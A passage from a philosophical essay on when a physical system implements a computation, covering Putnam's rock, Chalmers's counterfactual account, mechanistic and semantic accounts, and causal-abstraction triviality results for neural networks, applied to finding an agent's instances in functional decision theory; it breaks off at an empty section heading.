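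This requirement defeats the input memory. Take an automaton with three components, and suppose that the first always takes on whatever value the second had one step earlier. Give each of three regions its own input memory. If the regions hold the records a, b and c and the input I arrives, they will next hold aI, bI and cI, where aI is the record a with I added at the end. Now replace b with another record, b′, that maps to a different value:

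| Records now | Value of second component | Value the first component should have next | Record the first region has next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | aI |
| a, b′, c | 1 | 1 | aI |

The record aI would have to map to both 0 and 1. The mapping fails because the automaton's first component depends on its second, whereas the first physical region is unaffected by the second region. Choosing a different mapping can't fix this, because the first region has to respond physically to the second.

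The counterfactual requirement also helps with the notes on scratch paper that Yudkowsky and Soares allow a predictor to use. In Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program by hand. Chalmers says that the room contains two implementations, one in the person's brain and the other in the marks on paper, because changing a mark would have changed the marks it led to. On this account, a predictor who works through the agent's reasoning on paper may be implementing it in the marks. Notes lying in a drawer don't implement it, because no mark there leads to any other.

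### The size of a false implementation

Chalmers found that even this account admits some false implementations. In one, every region records the input and what all the regions contained. If three regions hold a, b and c and the input is I, each region next holds the whole string abcI. If b had been b′, each region would hold ab′cI instead. Because the string in every region identifies the full combination of earlier records, the mapping can assign the right value to each region.

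The records in such a system grow exponentially. If each record starts at length L, it has length 3L after one step (ignoring the input) and 9L after two. After 100 steps its length is 3¹⁰⁰ × L, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times the original. If each region started as a single atom, after 168 steps each would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, on the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰. With a thousand components, each region would pass that number in 27 steps.

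Chalmers argues that any implementation of Putnam's kind must grow at every step. Suppose there are n components with k possible values each. To be sensitive to everything that went before, each component has to distinguish kⁿ possibilities after one step and k to the power n² after two. Storing one of kᵐ possibilities takes a size proportional to m, so the system grows by a factor of n at each step. A system implementing an automaton complex enough to describe a brain would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

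The estimate assumes that a larger memory needs a larger object. A continuous quantity could in principle get around this, because a single number can have infinitely many digits. Shagrir mentions a 1990 result by Christopher Moore, who showed how to embed a universal Turing machine in the motion of one particle bouncing between mirrors. The binary digits of the particle's position encode the machine's tape. But a tiny disturbance would change the later digits, and the strong conditionals require a system to make the right transitions reliably. Ordinary matter is constantly jostled, so it probably could not store a large memory this way.

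That leaves the ever-growing system as a logical possibility. One could accept that something so vast does contain every computation, as Borges's Library of Babel contains every book. Chalmers would prefer to rule the system out, because it seems to him to lack the right causal structure. He suggests requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each of the automaton's transitions, or that the states be causally relevant in some suitable sense. He doesn't see how to spell out either requirement and leaves the problem open.

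### Why the components need separate regions

The account fails without the requirement of separate regions. Take an automaton with two components that can each be 0 or 1. We can treat its four complete states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, as the states of a finite-state automaton. Suppose that some system implements that simpler automaton, perhaps with a clock and a dial. We can then define "the first component is 1" as "the system is in a condition that maps to 10 or 11", and "the second component is 1" as "the system is in a condition that maps to 01 or 11". The system now seems to have two components, but we have only redescribed its conditions as a whole. Chalmers avoids this by requiring each component's value to correspond to the state of its own separate region.

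Sprevak makes the same point with prime numbers. We can encode a list of values as a single number by raising successive primes to those values and multiplying the results. The list [1, 2, 1] becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the list. A combinatorial automaton and its finite-state counterpart might therefore seem to be the same machine in two notations. The distinction between them depends on requiring the components to be physically independent, and Sprevak argues that separate regions are the wrong way to define that independence.

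First, he thinks real computers could do without separate regions. A machine could store different components in vibrations that occupy the same space at different frequencies, as AM radio signals do. Early computers stored data as pulses that traveled through the same tube of mercury and differed only in their timing. In a modern computer, an item of data can move from one part of memory to another while a pointer keeps track of it. Chalmers had raised the case of pointers himself, and suggested that a weaker kind of independence might be enough, or that such a machine implements a more complicated automaton in separate regions, from which one can derive the simpler automaton by mathematics alone. These cases don't refute Chalmers, because he claims only that his conditions are sufficient for implementation, but they do show that the conditions can't serve as a definition of it.

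Sprevak's more serious charge is that separate regions aren't sufficient either. By Putnam's argument, each of several neighboring regions inside a rock implements any finite-state automaton you like. If a mapping determines which events at the borders count as signals between the regions, the regions together go through whatever sequence of lists a combinatorial automaton prescribes. Sprevak adds that it isn't hard to give these transitions the force of strong conditionals, but he doesn't show how, and Chalmers's argument about recombination makes this step hard. If the second region had been in another condition, the first would have had to end up in a condition that the same mapping labels correctly, and the same must hold for every combination of conditions and at every later step. Chalmers gives a reason to think that only a system with the right causal structure, or one that grows without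 limit, could meet this requirement. Sprevak's argument works against a version of the account without strong conditionals, but he hasn't shown that a rock satisfies the full account.

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones they were meant to exclude. This would affect Chalmers's example of a conscious person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed. He says she can be described either as implementing an automaton with inputs, because her brain would respond if something stimulated her optic nerve or visual cortex, or as implementing a combinatorial automaton without inputs. If Brown is right, only the first description distinguishes her from a rock. The same problem would arise for a predictor's simulation that takes in no information once it has started.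 To show that it runs the agent's reasoning, one would have to consider how it would have responded to a different description of the situation.

Brown and Sprevak also doubt that combinatorial automata can represent algorithms faithfully. Brown points out that they can perform any computation in a single step. Sprevak gives the example of a Turing machine, whose head holds the instructions and whose tape holds the data. The head can reach a distant square only by passing over the squares in between. When the machine is rewritten as a combinatorial automaton, the head and squares become entries in one list, and any entry can affect any other at once. Adding special marks to the list could restore these distinctions, but other kinds of computer would need different and incompatible marks. So matching a combinatorial automaton isn't always enough for a decision theorist who wants instances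 to share an algorithm.

Egan (2012) agrees that the models cognitive scientists use don't typically meet Chalmers's conditions. But she denies that the mere possibility of deviant implementations makes computational explanation trivial, because it also depends on how a creature uses a computation to exercise some capacity.

### Scheutz's wall and the grouping of states

In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz doubts that counterfactual requirements belong in a theory of implementation. He argues mainly against Copeland, who proposed that an honest labeling of a wall must not be made up after the event and must support the right counterfactuals. Scheutz constructs a labeling under which a wall implements any finite-state automaton *with* inputs. He treats the wall's boundary as the place where inputs arrive. The boundary's condition during each interval stands for whatever input the automaton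 receives at that step, and the wall's inner condition in the next interval stands for the state the automaton should then enter.

He says this recipe is fixed in advance for every possible input. He also points out that a real computer stops working properly in a strong magnetic field, so it doesn't satisfy counterfactual requirements under all conditions either. Since he defines each labeling only for a particular string of inputs, he regards the counterfactual requirement as vacuously satisfied.

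Chalmers has an answer to both points. He allows a restriction that excludes extraordinary circumstances, and a strong magnetic field would probably count as one. Under ordinary conditions, a computer still responds correctly to an enormous range of inputs, while Scheutz needs a new labeling of the wall for each string. Chalmers also excluded vacuous satisfaction when he required the mapping to cover transitions that never occur.

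Scheutz raises a stronger objection, about the freedom to group physical states. In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), he argues that accounts that pair physical states with computational ones can't overcome Putnam's theorem. As Shagrir describes it, the remedy in Scheutz's *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (2001) is to start with a physical theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits, that already sorts physical states into types. The system's causal structure, described using those types, determines its *characteristic automaton*, and the system implements only automata that are no more complex than that one. A rock might implement something very complex if we sort its states by quantum mechanics, but presumably only simple automata if we use a theory of large objects. An engineer may choose whatever theory suits her purposes, but Shagrir objects that a functionalist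 can't choose the theory that makes brains complex and rocks simple on the ground that brains have minds, because she is trying to explain minds.

If a rock contains a clock and a dial, it implements every finite-state automaton without inputs, and Chalmers's strong conditionals don't prevent this. But nobody has shown that a rock implements a complex combinatorial automaton with inputs if its components must occupy separate regions and every transition must be reliable. Chalmers makes a good case that constructions like Putnam's can't produce such an implementation in any object of realistic size. He doesn't rule out that some grouping of a rock's microscopic states could, though he thinks Searle's wall almost certainly lacks the necessary causal organization. Shagrir, who is otherwise critical of Chalmers, accepts that very few systems implement very complex combinatorial automata.

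### Several computations in one device

Shagrir's own objection concerns systems that do have a rich causal structure. His device that computes AND or OR, depending on which voltages count as 1, satisfies every strong conditional under both mappings. He now adds a second device that emits 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if at least one input is below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. It computes AND under both mappings:

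| | 1 means "above 5 volts" | 1 means "above 2.5 volts" |
|---|---|---|
| **First device** | AND | OR |
| **Second device** | AND | AND |

If an engineer connects four devices in a row, alternating the two types and starting with the second, the circuit is a series of four AND gates under one mapping and alternates between AND and OR gates under the other. Each mapping treats voltages the same way throughout the circuit, so nobody is reinterpreting the parts one by one. Shagrir believes that one could build very large machines this way, each implementing two different automata of equal complexity. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, such a machine might have two minds.

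Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter might have more than one mind, just as a powerful computer might run two intelligent programs at once. The comparison is imperfect because two programs normally use different parts of the computer's memory or run at different times, while Shagrir's two automata use the same voltages at the same moments. But Chalmers's account doesn't rule out this overlap, and he holds that whether a system fits each description is an objective matter.

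The second device makes it harder for an agent to count her instances, even if she knows which function she computes. With 3 volts on each input wire, it emits about 3 volts. It computes AND under both mappings, but under one it has received two 0s and returned 0, while under the other it has received two 1s and returned 1. A large enough machine of this sort could compute an agent's decision function twice in the same events, with one situation and choice under the first mapping and a different situation and choice under the second.

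## Mechanistic, semantic and naturalness requirements

Chalmers's account leaves two kinds of case unresolved, objects that keep a record of their inputs and devices that run two automata in the same voltages. Some philosophers have tried to resolve them by adding requirements that don't concern counterfactuals. They require that the physical states in a group resemble one another, that the system's parts have the function of computing, or that its states represent something.

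For decision theory, an accidental duplicate is a good test of these proposals. Suppose stray matter in a distant galaxy happens to form a molecule-for-molecule copy of an agent, in surroundings like hers and facing the same choice. The copy has no designer and no ancestors, but it will choose as she does. If they are playing the twin prisoner's dilemma and her theory implies that the copy isn't an instance of her, she defects, the copy does too, and they both lose the gains from cooperating.

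### Similar physical states

Chalmers's result about input memories applied only to things that already behave in the right way, which rocks and pails don't. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that the right behavior is easy to add. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, sets out the argument. It relies on changing a system's *transducer layer*, the part that connects it to its surroundings, as the retina does for a person. Godfrey-Smith's example is a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents:

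| State | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | holds 5 cents | holds 10 cents |
| Holds 5 cents | holds 10 cents | empty, gives a Coke |
| Holds 10 cents | empty, gives a Coke | empty, gives a Coke and 5 cents |

To turn a bucket of water into this machine, we drop the coins into the water. Each coin puts the water into a new state, and the ripples disturb the air above in a way that depends on all the coins so far. We build an output device that detects the disturbance and releases a Coke whenever the coins have paid for one. Over three coins, the water has 15 possible states, including its starting state. Six of them count as "empty": the starting state and the states after 5 and 10, 10 and 5, 10 and 10, three 5s, and two 5s then a 10. The strong conditionals hold because the mapping covers every sequence of coins, including those that nobody inserts.

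According to Godfrey-Smith, a new transducer layer could make any sufficiently complex system behave just like an intelligent agent. A bucket of water with such a layer would then also implement the agent's automaton. The output device may seem to be what produces the intelligent behavior, but a mapping from the water's states to the automaton's states doesn't show this.

Godfrey-Smith's remedy is to require that the physical states mapped to one computational state be similar to one another. The water fails this requirement because its six "empty" states have little in common except how the output device treats them. Putnam's rock and Copeland's wall also fail, because Putnam and Copeland grouped the physical states only to fit the machine. The accidental duplicate passes because its states resemble one another exactly as the agent's do.

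This remedy is a problem for functionalists, who wanted to describe a mind's organization without regard to what the mind is made of. The remedy also requires a standard of similarity, and Chalmers saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states. A 1 may be an electric charge in a laptop's memory, a magnetized patch on its disk or a flash of light in a cable. These have little in common physically, but an engineer has good reason to count them all as 1.

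To avoid needing a general standard of similarity, Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing the system's organization. In the bucket, we might swap the state that follows a 10 and a 5 with the state that follows three 5s. Schiller thinks the water would then respond to later coins with different ripples, so we would have to adjust the output device. An obvious objection is that two states with the same dispositions would still have them after a swap. Schiller replies that the bucket's states have the same dispositions only under an arbitrary mapping of its outputs, which the swap would force us to redo. But this reply seems to depend on which ripples the output device can handle. A device built to handle the ripples after every possible sequence of coins would already handle the swapped states correctly.

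A test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini looks more promising. It requires each physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The rock warming in the sun fails because we can tell from its temperature, but not from "0", whether it is at the first 0 or the second. The bucket should fail as well, because we can work out which coins went in from the state of the water but not from "empty", and so should Chalmers's input memory. Like Godfrey-Smith's requirement, this one depends only on physical facts, so it treats the duplicate and the agent alike. But we can't apply it to a system's total physical state. Somebody who knew the position of every molecule in a laptop could presumably work out much of what it had just done, so we first have to choose a coarser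 description.

### Parts with the function of computing

Piccinini is also the main defender of the *mechanistic account*, which starts from the functions of a system's parts. A functional mechanism is an organized set of components, each with a function, like the organs of the digestive system. A computing system is a functional mechanism whose function is to process *vehicles*, such as strings of voltages, according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between parts of the vehicles, so that the same process could run in another material. The digestive system doesn't compute, because it has to break down actual food.

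The mechanistic account excludes Hinckfuss's pail, Putnam's rock and Searle's wall. Even if the molecules in the pail happened to match a human program for a second, no part of the pail would have the function of computing anything. Godfrey-Smith's bucket is a harder case because it is part of a device built to sell Coke, which as a whole has a function.

The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. Suppose a calculator malfunctions and displays 7335 for 6288 + 1048. On a purely causal account, the calculator has correctly computed some other function that gives 7335 for those inputs, but Piccinini can say that it has failed to add. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an occasional error doesn't end subjunctive dependence.

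A drawback is that we need to know where functions come from. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir note in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have based a system's goals on what its designers intended, how people use it, how it evolved, what it has learned, or its dispositions. If functions come from design, evolution or past learning, the accidental duplicate has none when it first appears and so computes nothing, even though it would answer 6288 + 1048 as well as the agent does. If functions depend only on present dispositions, the duplicate has all the functions the agent has.

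Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, claim that "there is no actual computation outside of a functional context". On their view, the duplicate therefore does not compute unless it can have functions without a history. They contrast their position with that of Chris Tucker, who identifies a computation by what a system actually does and uses outside norms only to decide what it is supposed to do. On Tucker's view, the duplicate computes even if there is nothing it is supposed to compute. Fresco and colleagues object that Tucker's view allows some forms of pancomputationalism.

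A historical account of functions is a poor guide for an agent looking for her instances, though it may suit a biologist who wants to know what an organ is for. The duplicate's choice matches hers because of how the duplicate is built now, and a billion years of evolution would not improve the match. Yudkowsky and Soares's alien calculators share no history with ours, although the aliens did design them.

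### States that represent something

According to the *semantic account*, a physical state can be part of a computation only if it represents something. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". If few things represent anything, then few things compute. A rock's temperatures don't represent anything, so the semantic account can block Putnam's and Searle's arguments whether or not the rock's states are similar.

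However, the semantic account only blocks triviality arguments if representation is rare. On some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The rock's temperature carries information about the sun, and every physical state carries information about something, so every system would again count as computing. If representation is a matter of free interpretation, nothing prevents Searle from interpreting his wall as WordStar. The account also fits computer science badly, because the mathematical theory of computation doesn't require a machine's symbols to mean anything. And since painting a picture also manipulates representations, the account's defenders still have to say which manipulations count as computing.

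The account's treatment of the duplicate depends on what determines a state's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the dispute with a variant of Putnam's Twin Earth story, in which A and B are physically identical, but A lives among water and B among "twater", a different liquid that looks the same. Externalists think that A's symbol stands for water and B's for twater, so they count A and B as being in different computational states. Internalists count the states as the same. Egan, an internalist, identifies computations by their *mathematical* contents, such as numbers and functions, which physical duplicates share.

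On Egan's view, the accidental duplicate computes what the agent computes, whereas an externalist would say it does so only if its symbols have the same contents as the agent's. If contents depend on past interactions with things, a creature that has just appeared may have no contents at all. Externalism would also separate instances that decision theorists want to group together. A and B would make the same choice in a twin prisoner's dilemma even if their rivers contained different liquids. A predictor's simulation raises a similar difficulty, since its symbols may represent the agent's neurons while her own thoughts represent the boxes.

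### One device, three functions

Even if some combination of these requirements excludes every rock and pail, we may still not know what an ordinary electronic device computes. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device with two input wires and one output wire. It emits 7–10 volts if exactly one input is at 7–10 volts, 0–3 volts if both inputs are at 0–3 volts, and 4–6 volts otherwise. The table shows its behavior under three mappings, omitting rows that differ only in the order of the inputs.

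| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | 4–10 is 1, 0–3 is 0 | 4–10 is 0, 0–3 is 1 | 7–10 is 1, 0–6 is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 and 0–3 | 0–3 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 0–3 and 4–6 | 4–6 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 0–3 and 7–10 | 7–10 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 and 4–6 | 4–6 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 4–6 and 7–10 | 7–10 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
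| 7–10 and 7–10 | 4–6 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| **Function computed** | | **OR** | **AND** | **XOR** |

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The OR and AND mappings divide the voltages at the same point and differ only in which side they call 1. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this difference in labeling *interpretative* indeterminacy. The XOR mapping groups 4–6 volts with 0–3 instead of with 7–10. They call this difference in grouping *functional* indeterminacy. No relabeling can turn OR into XOR, because swapping 1 and 0 throughout turns OR into AND. The same swap turns XOR into a function that gives 1 when the inputs are equal. Shagrir's earlier device showed indeterminacy in grouping, since its two mappings divided the voltages at different points.

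Relabeling can also change which arithmetic operation a device performs. A device that adds can multiply if each value x stands for 2ˣ. When it receives 1 and 2 and returns 3, we read it as receiving 2 and 4 and returning 8. Slide rules work this way, since they add lengths marked with a logarithmic scale and so multiply the numbers on the scale.

According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, the triviality arguments arise when nothing limits how we group states. A different difficulty arises when nothing limits how we label the states, because very simple machines then seem to solve problems that no Turing machine can.

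For an agent, labeling seems a less serious problem than grouping. If one voltage on the output wire opens a door for cooperation and another opens a door for defection, we can't swap their labels without misdescribing what the device does. When the output is a symbol inside a predictor, we can look at what the predictor does with it. The philosopher William MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory involves two calculators that label their outputs differently. Grouping is harder to settle from outside, and a new grouping can change both the situation and the choice, as in Shagrir's large machines.

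### What settles the grouping and the labels

Fresco and colleagues connect a circuit much like Shagrir's to a robotic arm. Low output voltages move the arm by up to 45 degrees, medium voltages by 45 to 90, and high voltages by more than 90. Watching the arm doesn't reveal whether the circuit computes AND or OR, because a movement of 60 degrees counts as "movement" if we set the threshold at 45 and as "no movement" if we set it at 90.

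Piccinini considers only a system's immediate surroundings, which for a nervous system are its sensory receptors and muscle fibers. He adds that computing systems usually perform their *maximal task*, the one that uses all the differences among their inputs and among their outputs that matter to how they work. The circuit would then compute a three-valued function, not AND or OR. Fresco and colleagues reply that engineers often don't use everything a component can do. For example, a processor's arithmetic unit has more inputs than it needs for any one operation. Fresco and colleagues would instead consider what the arm's movements are for in the larger system.

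Nir Fresco's coauthor Shagrir holds instead that a device implements all of these functions but normally computes only one of them, and that what its states represent determines which. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he agrees with Egan that computational theories refer only to vehicles and mathematical contents. But he argues that more specific content, such as whether a state represents movement, determines which mathematical function the system computes. This is awkward for Egan, who regards such content as a gloss that theorists add to a computational description. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she recognizes that if he is right, the computational description would be partly a gloss too.

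Others think nothing outside the device is needed. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst always choose the finest grouping, which for the device in the table distinguishes all three voltage ranges. They allow that the choice between AND and OR may depend on content, but they deny that it is a choice between computations. Piccinini likewise calls relabeling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver". Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker expect the fundamental physics of the system to settle everything. Chalmers accepts all the groupings that meet his conditions and sees no problem to solve.

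Scientists may be able to choose a description without resolving this dispute. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description of a cognitive system. That would help a neuroscientist who already knows which capacity she is trying to explain. But Fresco, Copeland and Wolf suggest that a single neuronal structure might perform several cognitive functions, each by a different computation. If so, there may be no single description to find. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) describe cases of indeterminacy as those where there is no fact of the matter about which function the system is computing.

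If a machine computes an agent's decision function under one acceptable grouping and something else under another, she needs to know whether its output would change with hers. She doesn't need a unique answer about what every device computes. Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst's rule, which selects the finest grouping, could even mislead her, because her function might appear only under a coarser one.

### Accepting that almost everything computes

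Paul Schweizer rejects the search for further requirements. He keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water has the same formal structure as a human mind under some mapping, but he denies that this structure is enough for having a mind. He points out that geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, so it would be odd if psychologists had one for being a mind. He thinks a computational theory of mind should begin with things that use language, make plans and learn, and then explain how they do it. A bucket does none of this, so there is nothing for the theory to explain. In an earlier paper, Schweizer grants that there is an "obvious and pragmatically indispensible sense" in which the hardware we build performs computations.

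This is a reasonable way to defend psychology against Putnam's argument, but it doesn't carry over directly to functional decision theory. Schweizer can say that the bucket runs the program but lacks a mind, because he thinks having a mind takes more than running the program. For Yudkowsky and Soares, computing the function is enough for subjunctive dependence, so they would have to add another condition to follow him. Schweizer requires inputs and outputs to be of the right concrete kind, such as real questions and real answers, but that condition would exclude a predictor's simulation along with the bucket.

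André Curtis-Trudel also accepts that every system implements every computation, but only relative to a *labeling scheme*, which groups physical states and then assigns a mathematical value to each group. In *Computation in Context*, he treats implementation as a relation among a system, a computation and a scheme. He borrows an analogy from Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks "how many?", the answer may be fifty-two or one, depending on whether they mean cards or packs. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because what to count is usually clear from context.

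Putnam's argument uses a new scheme for each automaton the rock is supposed to implement. Once we fix a scheme, whether a system implements a given automaton is an empirical question. Engineers have good reason to group a modern circuit's states into one range near 0 volts and another near 2 or 3, since they designed it to keep those ranges apart. Neuroscientists prefer groupings that respect what they know about the brain's structure. For a rock, we have no reason to prefer any scheme. Curtis-Trudel takes this to show only that describing the rock as a computer is unhelpful.

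Curtis-Trudel's view makes the accidental duplicate easy to classify, since any scheme that fits the agent's brain also fits the duplicate's. But the agent's question about her instances has no definite answer until a scheme is specified, just as "how many?" has none until someone says whether to count cards or packs. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general account of when to prefer one scheme to another. An agent who adopts a scheme because it picks out her instances needs some prior idea of what makes something an instance.

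Sprevak finds a drawback in every theory that defeats the triviality arguments, and tentatively proposes *pluralism* about implementation, on which the requirements vary with context. An engineer might rely on design and a neuroscientist on representation, and neither would have the whole truth about computing. Curtis-Trudel instead uses the simple mapping account in every context and lets only the scheme vary. A pluralist could allow decision theorists their own requirements, and could count the duplicate for their purposes even if a biologist wouldn't, but would still have to say what those requirements are.

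### Wolpert and Korbel's definition

David Wolpert and Jan Korbel's *What does it mean for a system to compute?* gives a mathematical definition of computation by a physical system. The definition is meant to cover both computers that people build, for which the designer chooses in advance how to read the physical states, and systems such as cells, brains and insect colonies, for which a scientist has to infer or impose a reading.

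A *dynamic system* consists of a set of states X, a set of times T, and a rule f. The rule says that a system in state x at time t will be in state f(t, t′, x) at a later time t′. An abstract computing machine is also a dynamic system, with its own states Y and rule g. To connect the two, Wolpert and Korbel use an encoding φ, which assigns to each machine state y a set φ(y) of physical states. Sets for different machine states may not overlap. The physical system *emulates* the machine if, for every y and all times t and t′ in T,

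f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

Every physical state that encodes y must evolve between t and t′ into a state that encodes whatever the machine would have reached from y by then. To use the physical system as a computer, we pick any state that encodes y, let the system run from that state, and decode the result.

Emulation is stricter than the simple mapping account because its condition covers every physical state that encodes y, including those that never occur. But it doesn't determine a single computation. Wolpert and Korbel's central question is which set of machines a given system emulates, and that set is often infinite. An agent who used their definition would ask whether the set includes a machine that computes her decision function.

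The definition alone would still include Chalmers's clock and dial, because each of their states leads reliably to the next. Wolpert and Korbel note that people usually also want to prevent the encoding and decoding from doing the computation. In an extreme case, the encoding would work out the answer and store it in the physical system's initial state, and the system would only have to stay in that state. They suggest limiting the time or memory that a Turing machine would need to encode and decode. One such limit is *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

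This limit would exclude most uses of the clock. Suppose we want a clock reading of 1,000,000 to stand for the state of a complicated program after a million steps. The reading is only seven digits long, but if the program has no shortcut, we have to run it for a million steps to find out which state the reading stands for. The limit would not exclude Putnam's A-and-B machine, because odd readings can stand for A and even ones for B. Decoding a reading then requires checking only its last digit, so any reliable clock still emulates that machine.

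## Causal abstraction and a triviality theorem for neural networks

A system can meet Wolpert and Korbel's definition without having a separate part for each step of the computation. Researchers can look for such parts directly in an artificial neural network, a program that passes numbers through successive layers of simple units. They can read every number inside the network, change one, and see what the network outputs. Nobody has that kind of access to a brain or a rock. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, is a precise version of Chalmers's idea that implementing a computation means sharing its causal structure, and it has also led to a new triviality argument.

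### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A small circuit with inputs A₁ to A₄ can do this:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
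- B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the output, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Each of these rules is XNOR, the opposite of XOR. An *intervention* overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both comparisons give 1, so C is 1. If we hold B₂ at 0, C becomes 0, even though the second pair of inputs still matches.

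Geiger and colleagues also hand-build a neural network that does the same task. In its first layer, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0. Both units are 0 if the first pair matches, and exactly one is 1 if it doesn't. Two more units do the same for the second pair. Later units combine the results so that the network's output is above 0 only if exactly one pair matches.

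To compare the network with the circuit, we assign the first two units to B₁ and the next two to B₂. We read each group as 1 if its two units are equal, and we read the output as C = 1 if it is 0 and as C = 0 otherwise. We then perform an *interchange intervention*, which copies values from one run into another. We run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, but replace the second group's values with those from a run in which the second pair was 1, 0. The output rises above 0, so C = 0, just as when we held B₂ at 0 in the circuit.

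The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the circuit, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the circuit, and τ converts network states into circuit states. If we apply i to the network, run it and convert the result with τ, we must get the same state as when we apply ω(i) to the circuit and run it. When each circuit variable has its own group of units and this condition holds for all interventions on those groups, the circuit is a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

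### Translating the network's variables

Networks that learn a task from examples rarely keep each step in its own units. In 2024, Geiger and other coauthors trained a network on the two-pairs task and couldn't find the circuit by grouping units, but found it after rotating the space of values that a layer's units can take.

A simple case shows why rotation helps. Suppose one unit holds p − q and another holds p + q, where p and q are the results of two comparisons. Neither unit holds p, but half their sum is p. To change p without changing q, we change both units by the same amount. Rewriting the two units' values as p and q loses no information because we can convert back.

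Geiger and colleagues call a reversible rewriting of this kind a *translation*. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. This is less strict than Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, which would exclude the trained network if we treated its units as the regions.

How liberal causal abstraction is depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit, in which D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ works out the final answer from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. No variable compares the second pair on its own. But D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a translation that uses both variables can recover the missing comparison, and with it the first circuit. Holding B₁ at 1 then corresponds to holding D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ to respond only to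 A₃ and A₄. Many people would deny that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm, because we have to rewire it to make it behave as if it did.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we may translate each layer in any reversible way, a neural network that does a task implements every algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

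1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite strings of text are countable.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer, in the sense that some setting of the layer's units leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
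5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. The third assumption may fail in theory for a model with a large vocabulary, but the paper cites evidence that it usually holds in practice.

The proof constructs a translation for each layer. Suppose we want some layer to contain the step B₂:

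1. We choose new coordinates for the layer so that each coordinate, by itself, has a different value for every state that can arise there. This is possible because there are only countably many such states and uncountably many real numbers.
2. The coordinate we assign to B₂ therefore identifies the whole run so far, including the input. We work out what B₂ should be in that run and label the coordinate's value accordingly.
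3. An interchange intervention replaces this coordinate with its value from another run. This usually produces a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, so we may pair it with any unused state of the layer. We work out what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and pick a state that leads the network to that output. There are always enough such states, because they are uncountable and the combinations are countable.

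In the last step, we have to run the algorithm ourselves to know which state to pick. The network only supplies states that lead to each output. The coordinates resemble the ever-growing records in Chalmers's false implementations, except that each record fits into a single number of unlimited precision.

The theorem covers more than Putnam's result about the rock, which matched one run of an automaton without inputs. It applies to every input and to every intervention that copies values from other runs. So requiring the right counterfactuals doesn't prevent triviality if we place no limit on translations.

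But the theorem doesn't imply that every network implements every algorithm, because the translation has to leave the inputs and outputs unchanged. A network that gives a wrong answer in an ordinary run therefore can't implement an algorithm that gives the right one. In this respect, the theorem resembles Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs.

The theorem raises the same problem as Chalmers's input memory for a decision theorist who wants instances to share an algorithm. Suppose a predictor's network always outputs the agent's choice and meets the theorem's other assumptions. If all translations are acceptable, the network implements her algorithm and also every rival to it.

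### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

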